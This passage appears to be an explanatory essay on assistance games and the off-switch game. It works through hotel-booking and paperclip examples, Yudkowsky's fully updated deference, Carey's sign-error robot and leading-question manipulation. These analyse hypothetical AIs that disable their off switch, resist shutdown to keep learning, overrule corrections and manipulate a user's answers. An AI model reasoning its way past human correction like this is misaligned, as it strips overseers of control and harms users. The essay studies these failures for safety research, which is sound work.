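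Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave REVOIR an imperfect model of its users and made the simulated user reply to one question in five with something like "Just go with your best guess." When the first answer was final, REVOIR still scored higher than the other methods. Nine people then judged some of the conversations. They agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore accept more first answers than the simulated one did, which would reduce the value of asking.

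The prior matters as much as the model of behaviour. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a company could estimate it from data about its users, but that anyone studying worst cases should include as wide a range of preferences as possible. He worried more about considerations that are missing altogether. Facebook, for instance, could measure how much people used the site but not how much they regretted it. Similarly, a robot whose prior covers only paperclips and staples would never ask whether the person wanted drawing pins.

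Hadfield-Menell also said that building assistance games into the AI systems of 2021 wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk. Systems powerful enough to be a threat would need to track their uncertainty about people's goals far better than the methods of the time allowed. He valued the games mainly as a way to analyse the problem and find research directions. Since then, language models have made it possible to represent a preference as a sentence, which helps with preferences that nobody could write as a list of numbers. But REVOIR still uses only five guesses to represent what a user might want.

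Finally, the person may not know θ. Someone from a society without tea or coffee can't say which they prefer, so a robot that asks shouldn't treat the answer as settled. Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others studied a version of the game in which the person learns their own preferences by trying things. The robot does best if it lets them try several drinks before drawing conclusions, and it can sometimes help them choose what to try.

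## The off-switch game: why an uncertain robot waits for approval

The robot in the staples game could ask a question, but nobody could stop it once it had chosen a batch. Turning a machine off is the oldest proposed safeguard. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned cutting the power at strategic moments as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. But a machine may have a reason to resist, like the stock-trading AI in the Facebook thread. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when a robot would not interfere with its off switch.

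### Three moves

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The person can tell whether U is good or bad for her. The robot has only a range of possible values for U, with a probability for each. It moves first and can do one of three things:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
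- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. If she presses the switch, the result is worth 0. If she doesn't, the robot goes ahead and the result is worth U.

As in every assistance game, the robot's payoff is the same as the person's.

A rational person stops the plan when U is negative and allows it otherwise, so a robot that waits ends up with the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U, so it compares averages over the values it considers possible. Acting is worth the average of U, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both, because it avoids the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

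Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to Good's theorem, since the robot learns from the person's choice whether U is above or below zero. In his lectures, Russell explains the reasoning from the robot's side. The human might switch the robot off, but only if the robot is doing something wrong. The robot doesn't know what "wrong" is, but it knows that it doesn't want to do anything wrong, so it should let the human switch it off.

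Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried adding to a robot's existing objective so that it would accept a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### Alice's hotel

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a numerical example, which Neth repeats in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) before questioning how far the theorem applies. A robot assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

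The average of that range is 10, so booking at once is worth 10. There is a 0.6 chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average, and a 0.4 chance that she wouldn't, in which case it is worth −20 on average. If the robot proposes the hotel and waits, she turns it down whenever she wouldn't like it, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings she prevents (0.4 × 20).

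Neth also considers a more confident robot, which believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice and is 90 per cent sure that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The theorem still holds, but the robot gains only half a point by waiting. If reading the message takes up time worth one point to Alice, the robot should book without asking. In Russell's example, the robot should still wait even if the interruption lowers her payoff by almost 8 points.

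### A robot that already knows

Suppose the robot is certain that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice. If she never makes mistakes, she will approve it, so waiting and booking at once are both worth 10. If there is a 1 per cent chance that she refuses by mistake, waiting is worth 9.9, and the robot does better by booking without her approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice for a robot that is certain of its plan's value only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot that is sure its plan is good has an incentive to disable the switch.

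The robot makes the same calculation if its certainty is mistaken. Suppose Alice would actually rate the hotel at −30. The robot has no doubt that it is worth 10, so it can only interpret her refusal as an error. (A robot that is certain the hotel is bad has no reason to wait either, since it can switch itself off.)

Even a robot that is very unsure what Alice wants may have no reason to wait. If it earned a fixed commission for each booking, it would book at once rather than risk a refusal. Like the purchasing agent that earned points for any delivery, it would gain nothing from satisfying her tastes.

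Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalize this point by replacing the person's choice with a random event unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike. If the robot goes ahead with probability p, waiting is worth p times the average of U. This is between 0, the value of switching off, and the average of U, the value of acting, so waiting is never better than both. The robot has a reason to wait only if the person's decision is evidence about whatever the robot counts as success.

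Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot might know exactly what a person wants but lack some fact that she has. For example, the robot could know that Alice likes expensive hotels near the venue but not know that her conference has moved to another city. It is then unsure of U, and it benefits from waiting as long as its payoff is the same as hers.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Alice decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth. She then turns down a good hotel with probability e and accepts a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is now worth

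(1 − e) × 18 + e × 0.4 × (−20) = 18 − 26e.

Booking at once is worth 10, so the robot waits only while e is below 8/26, or about 0.31.

The 26 is the sum of G = 18, the amount the good cases add to the hotel's average value, and L = 8, the amount the bad cases subtract. Booking at once is worth G − L, and waiting is worth G − e(G + L). So if booking looks better than doing nothing, the robot waits only while e is below L/(G + L). The table applies this rule to several ranges of belief.

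| What the robot thinks the hotel is worth | Book at once | Wait, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −90 to 110 | 10 | 30.25 | 40% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The first four robots all expect the hotel to be worth 10 on average. The less sure they are, the more mistakes they tolerate from Alice, but the limit never reaches 50 per cent, because G is larger than L whenever booking looks worthwhile. So however uncertain the robot is, it won't wait for someone who is wrong half the time. The last row is Neth's confident robot, which would bypass Alice if it thought she was wrong about one time in fifty.

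The robot stops waiting at the error rate where Alice's refusal no longer convinces it not to book. Suppose e is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the hotel would still be worth 5 on average after Alice said no. If the robot had to obey her, waiting would be worth only 7.6. If it could listen and then do what it liked, it would book the hotel regardless of her answer, which is worth 10 on average. Neth uses this difference to separate learning Alice's answer, which can't make the robot's expected result worse, from promising to obey it, which can.

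These calculations treat every mistake as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The chance that she lets the robot go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, Alice turns down a hotel worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but accepts one worth −40 less than 2 per cent of the time. Over the range from −40 to 60, she is wrong about 14 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth about 16.5. If she erred just as often but regardless of the stakes, waiting would be worth only about 14.4. Knowing how often Alice errs is therefore not enough for the robot to decide whether to wait.

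For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the better alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, or spread, of its beliefs about U. E[π′] measures how sharply the person's chance of letting the robot go ahead rises as U rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if her corrections were unrelated to U, and the first term is what it gains because they depend on U. When Δ is negative, the robot acts if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

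"The Off-Switch Game" gives an example where waiting is wrong, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child is a very poor judge of its driving. Both are reasons to ignore the child.

Other researchers have extended the analysis. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates the person's values from what she communicates. This robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If she isn't, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone.

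Alice may also fail to respond. In the off-switch game, the robot goes ahead unless she presses the switch. If she misses the message with probability m, waiting is worth 18(1 − m) + 10m, or 18 − 8m, which is never less than the 10 that booking at once is worth. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch just because nobody is watching it, but the switch gives Alice little protection if she misses most messages. If she misses nine out of ten, she ends up with a hotel she dislikes 36 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if the robot never told her. A rule that requires an explicit yes would protect her better, but the robot would have more reason to break it. Waiting would then be worth 18 − 18m, so the robot would do better to book at once if she missed more than 44 per cent of its messages.

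### Why more doubt isn't always better

Making a robot as uncertain as possible has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a company that sells a robot to customers it doesn't know. The robot gets a rough signal of what each customer wants. If the company programmed it to treat this signal as very unreliable, the robot would stay uncertain and be more willing to wait, but it would also ignore useful information about its customer.

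Suppose there are eight hotels, and Alice has hinted that she wants the one by the river. A robot that ignores the hint has to pick one of the eight to propose, and it will usually pick wrongly. Alice can refuse the bad proposals, but she still won't have a room. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

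This complicates any plan to make a capable system safe by keeping it uncertain. Developers want the system to learn what its users like, but as it learns, it has less reason to wait for their approval.

### Orders the robot can disobey

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits has to accept the person's decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step and may disobey it. They noted that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

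"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always follows orders with one that treats each order as evidence about what the person wants, then does whatever seems best for that person. If the second robot's model of the person is accurate, it does at least as well on average, and the two do equally well only if every order is the best possible one. Suppose Alice has complained about noise on twenty trips and then tells the robot to book a room above a nightclub. The obedient robot books it, while the other may conclude that she misread the listing and choose a quieter room.

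In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the second robot's advantage grew as it learned, and it obeyed less often. Eventually it followed the person's orders only when they called for the best action. Its long-run advantage was larger with people who made more mistakes, but it learned from them more slowly because their orders were less reliable evidence.

The off-switch robot responds to unreliable people by not consulting them, while the robot in this study always listens but sometimes overrules them. Counting the second robot's questions or checking whether it pays attention would not reveal the problem, which appears only when it disagrees with someone.

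Milli and colleagues still recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong in some way. The robot could obey every order for an initial period, or it could infer the preferences that best explain the person's orders, ignoring what it believed beforehand. They proved that a robot using the second method follows the first order whenever any other robot that learns from orders would.

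### Approval and clarification

When a robot requests approval, it presents one plan for the person to accept or refuse. If it asks a clarifying question about what she meant, her answer can lead it to a plan it wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Russell lists both among the behaviours that result from assistance games, along with deference and allowing itself to be switched off.

Suppose Alice tells the robot to "book a hotel for the conference". The robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she wants the hotel next to the venue and a 0.4 chance that she wants a quiet one outside town. The right hotel is worth 30, the wrong one −20, and no booking 0.

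| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Books the hotel next to the venue | 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 |
| Proposes that hotel and books nothing if she refuses | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| Asks which kind of hotel she wants | 30 |

Asking for approval avoids the wrong hotel but leaves Alice without a room in four cases out of ten. Asking the clarifying question gets her the right hotel every time. The robot could do the same by proposing the quiet hotel after she refuses the first one, but it would have to interrupt her twice.

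The inequality from the omelet example covers both. If U(a) is the value of action a to the person, it is

E[maxₐ U(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)],

where E stands for the robot's average over everything it considers possible. If the only options are to go ahead or do nothing, the left side becomes the average of max(U, 0), and the inequality is the off-switch theorem. In that case a yes or no is all the information the robot needs. If the quiet hotel is also an option, a no tells the robot to reject one hotel, but it may still need a further answer before it can book another.

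Asking a clarifying question can remain worthwhile at a higher error rate than asking for approval. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking for approval is worth 18 − 26e, as before, and the clarifying question is worth 30 − 50e. When e is 0.35, approval is worth 8.9 and the question is worth 12.5. Booking at once is worth 10, so the robot would ask which hotel she wants but wouldn't ask for her approval. A robot that never seeks permission may therefore still ask useful questions.

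Proposing a plan for approval has an advantage over asking a question when the robot hasn't thought of everything. If the hotel next to the venue has tripled its prices, Alice won't learn this from the question "Near the venue or quiet?", but she will from a proposal that includes the price. The game assumes that she can judge the plan correctly, which requires the robot to describe it properly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for future work the case where she is unsure about the plan. Their robot at least has no reason to hide the price, because its payoff falls with hers if she approves a hotel she would have refused had she known the price. Loosemore's nanny, by contrast, would gain from getting its programmers to agree to a drip they didn't understand.

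## Robots that stop deferring: wrong models, learned certainty and influenced answers

Alice's robot waits for her approval because it doesn't know what she wants and expects to learn this from her decision. Researchers have found several ways such a robot can stop waiting for her or obeying her, even if it aims only to serve her.

### Learned certainty

Suppose the robot books hotels for Alice for a year and learns from each acceptance and refusal. At first it believed that a certain kind of hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Now it believes the value is between 5 and 15. The average is still 10, so booking at once is worth 10. Alice would approve at every value in the new range, so waiting for her approval is also worth 10. Any delay makes waiting worth less, so the robot books without telling her.

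Under the off-switch theorem, a robot has a reason to wait only if it thinks its plan might turn out badly, and this robot no longer thinks so. If its beliefs are right, nothing has gone wrong, because Alice wanted the hotel and the robot saved her from reading a message. Most people would find an assistant tiresome if it still asked about every booking after a year.

Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" is a more serious objection, because it applies to a robot that is still uncertain. Such a robot can foresee that it will learn what it needs to know, and this gives it a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work, sets out the argument with three possible goals. The blogger Scott Alexander retold it with office supplies in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).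 (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.)

In Alexander's version, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue was wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50 per cent each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory run of the right product is worth 100 and one of the wrong product 0. People know what they want but would run the factory only 60 per cent as well as the AI, and finding out which product they want would take time worth 5.

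| What the AI does next | Value, by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off and run the factory | 60 |
| Stays on, learns what they want and makes that | 95 |

Without the last row, the AI lets itself be switched off, even though it thinks people are much worse at running factories. This is the argument for building AI systems that are uncertain about their objectives, and it gets stronger as the number of possibilities grows. With twenty products left, a guess would be worth only 5. But with the last row included, the AI resists, because that row is worth more than any other.

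Alexander's comic version of the story ends with the AI asking people their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills them all and covers the universe with red paperclips. The AI asks a clarifying question and uses the answer, but only to choose the colour. It was always going to make paperclips, and it ignores people's attempt to stop it. So a system can want to know what people want and still refuse to defer to them.

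Building an AI that thinks it can't learn the right product by watching people would not rescue the proposal. The AI was willing to hand over the factory only because it thought people's choices reflected the right answer, and if they do, it can learn from them. If no observation could ever settle the question, the AI behaves as though its goal were fixed, as Russell himself points out. Arbital concludes that the AI needs some way of believing that its own reasoning about its goal will go wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account, including people's attempts to shut it down, but the entry offers no design for such an AI.

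### Russell's reply

Russell replied in Alexander's post that staying on to watch people is itself an action, so the AI should announce it and let the person refuse, as with any other plan in the off-switch game. He saw nothing to worry about if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. But if the AI might be using up scarce resources or blocking train tracks while it watches, the person may have a good reason to switch it off, and an AI that shares the person's objective should allow it.

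In the table's terms, the programmer who presses the switch while the AI is only watching gives it evidence that watching is worth less than 60, not 95. An AI that maximises what people actually want has to take this evidence into account. Yudkowsky's AI has a different objective, which overlaps with people's wishes only on colour. It can accept that people have good reasons to switch it off and still achieve more of its objective by continuing.

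They also disagreed about how long an AI would keep learning. Russell described an AI that starts with weak assumptions and gradually converges, acting cautiously and asking permission on the way. Yudkowsky replied that it would stop exploring well before it was certain, as soon as it expected no further evidence worth gathering. It could keep asking for a long time if the stakes were high. For a plan worth a million points, a question that uses up one point is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in a million of preventing a total loss. But the AI would eventually run out of such questions, and people's safety would then depend on the accuracy of what it had learned.

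Yudkowsky's side also doubted that anyone could build such an AI, because current training methods offer no obvious way to include uncertainty about the goal. Russell said this was true only of systems based entirely on deep learning, and that AlphaZero, for example, also uses traditional search. Yudkowsky accepted that systems like AlphaZero could pursue clear goals in worlds their programmers fully understood, but said nobody knew how to direct one at real paperclips rather than webcam pictures of them. The Minecraft assistant described earlier is a later system, similar to AlphaZero, that includes uncertainty about a person's goal, but its makers knew every block of its world and every house plan.

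### The wrong range

Suppose the robot still thinks Alice would rate the hotel somewhere from 5 to 15, but she would actually rate it at −30. The robot books the hotel, like the earlier robot that was wrongly certain of its plan. Its model of what people might want is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out what they actually want.

Alice can't correct the robot by cancelling its bookings. Suppose she cancels every one, and the robot uses the model in which people err mostly when little is at stake (with β at 10, as before). Under that model she is more likely to cancel a hotel worth 5 than one worth 15, so after twenty cancellations the robot's estimate falls below 6. It can never fall below 5, because the robot started by giving lower values zero probability, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The robot therefore keeps booking the hotel and concludes that Alice keeps making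 mistakes.

Russell replied that nobody should build a robot like this. He thought the paperclip argument described an AI that was completely certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A robot that allows even a small chance of being wrong behaves differently. Under the same model, a robot that is 99 per cent sure the hotel is worth 10, and gives a 1 per cent chance to −30, stops booking after three cancellations.

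Russell added that a slightly wrong final goal needn't be a disaster. If the AI's goal differs from people's by 0.1 per cent, they might still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky expected a much larger error. He thought any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. He also argued that a perfect rule would make correction unnecessary but wouldn't make the AI accept it, so if the designers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

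Russell denied that learning the goal merely moves the difficulty elsewhere. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, he said, but people can write a procedure that finds it and prove the procedure correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. The comparison supports Russell on that point, but people can check a square-root procedure against the definition of a square root, and they have no such definition of what a person wants.

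Alexander declined to say whether Russell or Yudkowsky was right. He thought Yudkowsky was right if an AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing could correct, and that Russell was right otherwise.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that considering a wide range of possibilities may not be enough to keep a robot deferring. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) His robot has an accurate prior over the unknown preference θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But in 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus in the formula the robot uses to interpret θ, and the robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

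The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Because of the error, it values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan, in truth | Risky plan, with the sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ is 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

A person who knows θ tells the robot which plan to choose. The faulty robot understands the order and learns θ from it, but it rates the risky plan higher in both rows, so it chooses that plan whatever the person says. It resembles the purchasing agent that earned points for any delivery, except that its builders meant it to serve the user. In the 5 per cent of cases where θ is 1 and the formula is wrong, the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person gives orders.

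Carey then added an off switch that the person can use once the robot has started on the risky plan, and tried several ways of making it work. For each, he asked whether the person could give orders in a way that made the average result positive.

| Design | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | Best average result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
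| Switch overrides the robot | Shuts down | Positive |
| Switch overrides, but the robot can avoid the place where it works | Takes the detour | Negative |
| Robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | Zero |
| Shutting down pays the same as carrying on, and the detour is slightly costly | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but the detour is slightly profitable | Takes the detour | Negative |

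In the second design, the person can always order the safe plan and switch the robot off if it starts the risky one. That yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The last two designs use a method called utility indifference, which rewards the robot for shutting down so that it has no preference between shutting down and continuing. Carey thought this method too fragile, because the robot might find a use for the parts of its own off switch. If the robot were always perfectly indifferent, its behavior would be unpredictable. If it deferred to the person in every tie, the person would make almost all the decisions, and there would be little point in building an autonomous robot.

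Russell's reply about the prior does apply to this scenario. If the robot gave the sign error a 10 per cent probability and then learned that θ was 1, it would value the risky plan at 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 54 = −39.6 and choose the safe one. But the designers would have to think of that error in advance, and people want an off switch for the occasions when everything else has failed. Carey argued that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and that real systems will rely on shortcuts that contain mistakes of their own.

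To test a robot's model before trusting it, Milli and colleagues had proposed a robot that follows orders for a while, checks how well its model predicted them, and keeps deferring permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey described a robot that passes this check and still fails. Suppose Alice always books the garden side of a hotel, but the robot's records don't distinguish it from the motorway side. The robot correctly predicts every time that she will book this hotel, so it stops deferring after the trial period and always books the motorway side.

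*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that this kind of robot treats a shutdown command as evidence about what the person wants. Milli and colleagues studied robots whose models were mostly good enough to catch people's errors, while Carey studied a robot whose model was wrong. To decide which result applies to a real system, people need to know whether its model is right, but an off switch is meant to work even when they don't know that.

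Carey wanted a shutdown module that was small and simple enough to verify, that would override a robot whatever was wrong with the rest of it, and that the robot would have no incentive to remove. He thought it was feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard requirements for a correctable AI across a class of problems that includes an off switch and a way for the AI to tamper with its own rewards. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the AI considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. The nanny that needed approval before starting anything worked in a similar way.

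### Robots that doubt the answer

Neth's hotel example drops the assumption that the robot has perfect access to Alice's preferences. A robot that was 90 per cent sure she wanted the room would book it without asking her if she gave the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Neth points out that the argument works for any error rate above zero if the robot is confident enough, so it can still apply if Alice is more reliable than that. For example, a robot that thinks the hotel is worth between −1 and 99 books without asking once it expects a wrong answer one time in ten thousand.

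Even when Alice isn't careless, errors can arise because the robot mishears her, or because she lies, deceives herself or bargains. Programmers could try to make the robot ignore these possibilities. But Neth expects that a machine with such a naive view of people would be bad at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that nobody would use it for anything important.

Someone could also defend the robot, since a confident assistant with an unreliable employer is right to trust its own judgment. Neth agrees that this is reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify Alice's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over her preferences is presumably just as hard. This seems to me the most important of Neth's points

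, because it applies even to a robot that reasons perfectly.

Neth's other objection is that the robot may not want to learn at all. Good's theorem, as noted earlier, can fail for agents that dislike risk or may not update their beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse a free answer because the answer might mislead it.

Suppose the robot can book a familiar hotel worth 12 to Alice, or a new one that she is equally likely to love (20) or hate (−20). It can ask her first without penalty, and her answer is right nine times out of ten. A robot that maximizes expected value asks, because asking is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.45 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 14, which is more than 12. A cautious robot might start from the worst possible result and add each improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. It would value asking at −20 + 0.95² × 32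 + 0.45² × 8, or about 10.5. The familiar hotel is worth 12, so this robot books it without asking.

The robot can't ask and then ignore the answer. If Alice said she would love the new hotel, the robot would value it at −20 + 0.9² × 40 = 12.4 and book it. Before asking, it can predict that an answer might lead it to take a gamble it currently rejects. Designers could avoid the problem by not building robots of this type, but Neth replies that many people are cautious in this way and might want their assistants to be cautious too.

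Even an ordinary robot may doubt that it will update correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that any chance of a faulty update makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. This is a sound objection to any guarantee that a robot will defer, but it is weaker evidence of how often a robot would refuse, and Neth gives no estimate. He argues that one failure to defer could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough to make failures likely.

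### What Alice can't see

The off-switch game also assumes that Alice can judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the robot each know something the other doesn't. In an invented example, Alice knows whether she is sure to travel, and the robot knows whether the room is refundable. Each possibility has a 50 per cent chance, and at first the robot can only ask for approval, without sharing what it knows.

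| | Alice is sure to travel | Alice may not travel |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable room | 20 | 5 |
| Non-refundable room | 20 | −25 |

If the robot always asks, Alice approves when she is sure to travel. When she isn't, the room is worth −10 to her on average, so she refuses, and she turns down some refundable rooms that would have been worth 5. The robot does better if it books refundable rooms without asking and asks only about the others. Booking a refundable room at once is worth 12.5 on average, compared with 10 for asking, so this policy raises the overall average from 10 to 11.25. Alice never makes a mistake, given what she knows, and the robot has the same payoffs as she does, but it still books without asking her half the time.

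Alice benefits from this arrangement, and the robot would have no reason to bypass her if it could add the word "refundable" to its request. But she would have to trust the word, and a robot that earned a commission on each booking could use it even if it were false.

### Answers that the robot can influence

The robots in these cases do not influence Alice's answers, but a robot may be able to. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes updating values as a way for an agent to select its future values. One can picture the agent as a series of agents, each using new information to decide what the next will value. An agent that cares which values are selected has a motive to influence that information. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) also examines agents that influence what they learn.

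Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that Alice wants a quiet hotel and a 0.3 chance that she wants a large chain hotel. The robot earns 50 for booking a chain hotel if she wants one, but only 20 for booking a quiet hotel if she wants one, because quiet hotels are hard to find. It earns 0 for booking the wrong kind. The robot can ask a fair question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading one, "The chain hotel is fine, isn't it?" People who prefer the chain say yes to the leading question, and so do six out of seven people who want somewhere quiet.

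| Question | Robot whose goal is whatever Alice says | Robot that treats her answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 29 | 29 |
| Leading | 47 | 17 |

The first robot asks the leading question because it gets a yes 90 per cent of the time, and a yes gives it an easier goal. The second robot's model accounts for the fact that most people who say yes actually want the quiet hotel. It would learn less from the leading question and expects it would then choose worse, so it asks the fair one. Both robots ask before acting and do what they are told, but the first robot's goal depends on what Alice says, while the second's depends on something it can't change. Loosemore's critics worried about machines that rewired their programmers, but here the first robot can influence its own goal just by asking a leading question.

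Assistance games answer this objection by building the second robot, with θ fixed before play starts. The answer works only if the robot knows how leading questions affect people. If it thinks the person would answer both questions truthfully, it expects 29 either way. It then has no motive to manipulate her but also no reason to prefer the fair question, and if it happens to ask the leading one, the result is worth 17. Neth sets aside the possibility that a proposal might change what Alice wants, but warns that it may matter and that being able to switch a robot off wouldn't solve it.

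### Correcting a robot in one move

By contrast, the more recent *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes assistance games in which a person can always correct the robot with a single action, however wrong its first guess was.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall one, with one block beside the stack and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

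An ordinary robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place their block beside the column, while someone who wants the tall shape could place it beside the column or on top. If the robot starts with a 0.25 probability for wide and sees a block beside the column, its probability for wide rises only to 0.4. It still considers tall more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape. It builds the tall shape in both cases. Whenever its starting probability for wide is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can't stop it from building the tall one.

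The alternative robot expects people to choose moves partly to show it what they want. Someone who wants the tall shape has a slight reason to place their block on top, because that leaves an ordinary robot in no doubt. The alternative robot therefore infers that someone who places a block beside the column wants the wide shape. It becomes certain after one move, as long as it initially gave the true goal some probability, however small.

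Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, under certain conditions, one round of this reasoning produces the best possible strategies for the whole game. Every goal must have its own signal, sending the signal must not lower the result, and the true goal must be among the candidates. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. Checking the conditions and finding the strategies takes no more computation than planning with a known goal. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier staples game, because the person gave up 2 cents to teach the robot.

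The example has only two goals and involves no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would send the right signals. Suppose someone who wants the tall shape ignores the robot and chooses between their two good moves at random. Half the time they place their block beside the column, and the robot confidently builds the wrong shape. If the chance that a person wants the wide shape is 0.25, the signal-reading robot scores 1.25 on average with people who ignore it, and the ordinary robot scores 1.5. With people who do signal, the signal-reading robot scores 2 every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot gives people more control however accurate its model of them is, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But it also responds strongly to moves that people didn't intend as signals.

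They call a robot "corrigible" if a person can steer it to any goal on its list. This improves on the ordinary robot, but it doesn't help with Carey's sign error, or with a third shape that nobody put on the list. The method works by removing the robot's uncertainty in one step. After that, the robot has no more reason to wait for approval than the one whose range for the hotel ran from 5 to 15.

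## Language-model agents given incomplete instructions

In an assistance game, the robot asks questions because its designers wrote a person's preferences into its reward. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Developers produce it by training, and nobody can read its objective from a formula. To test whether these agents ask for clarification, researchers take a task that agents can complete, remove a detail they need, and give them a way to ask for it.

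### Removing the details

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 285 tasks with incomplete instructions. They adapted the tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, in which agents choose among many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair faults in real programs.

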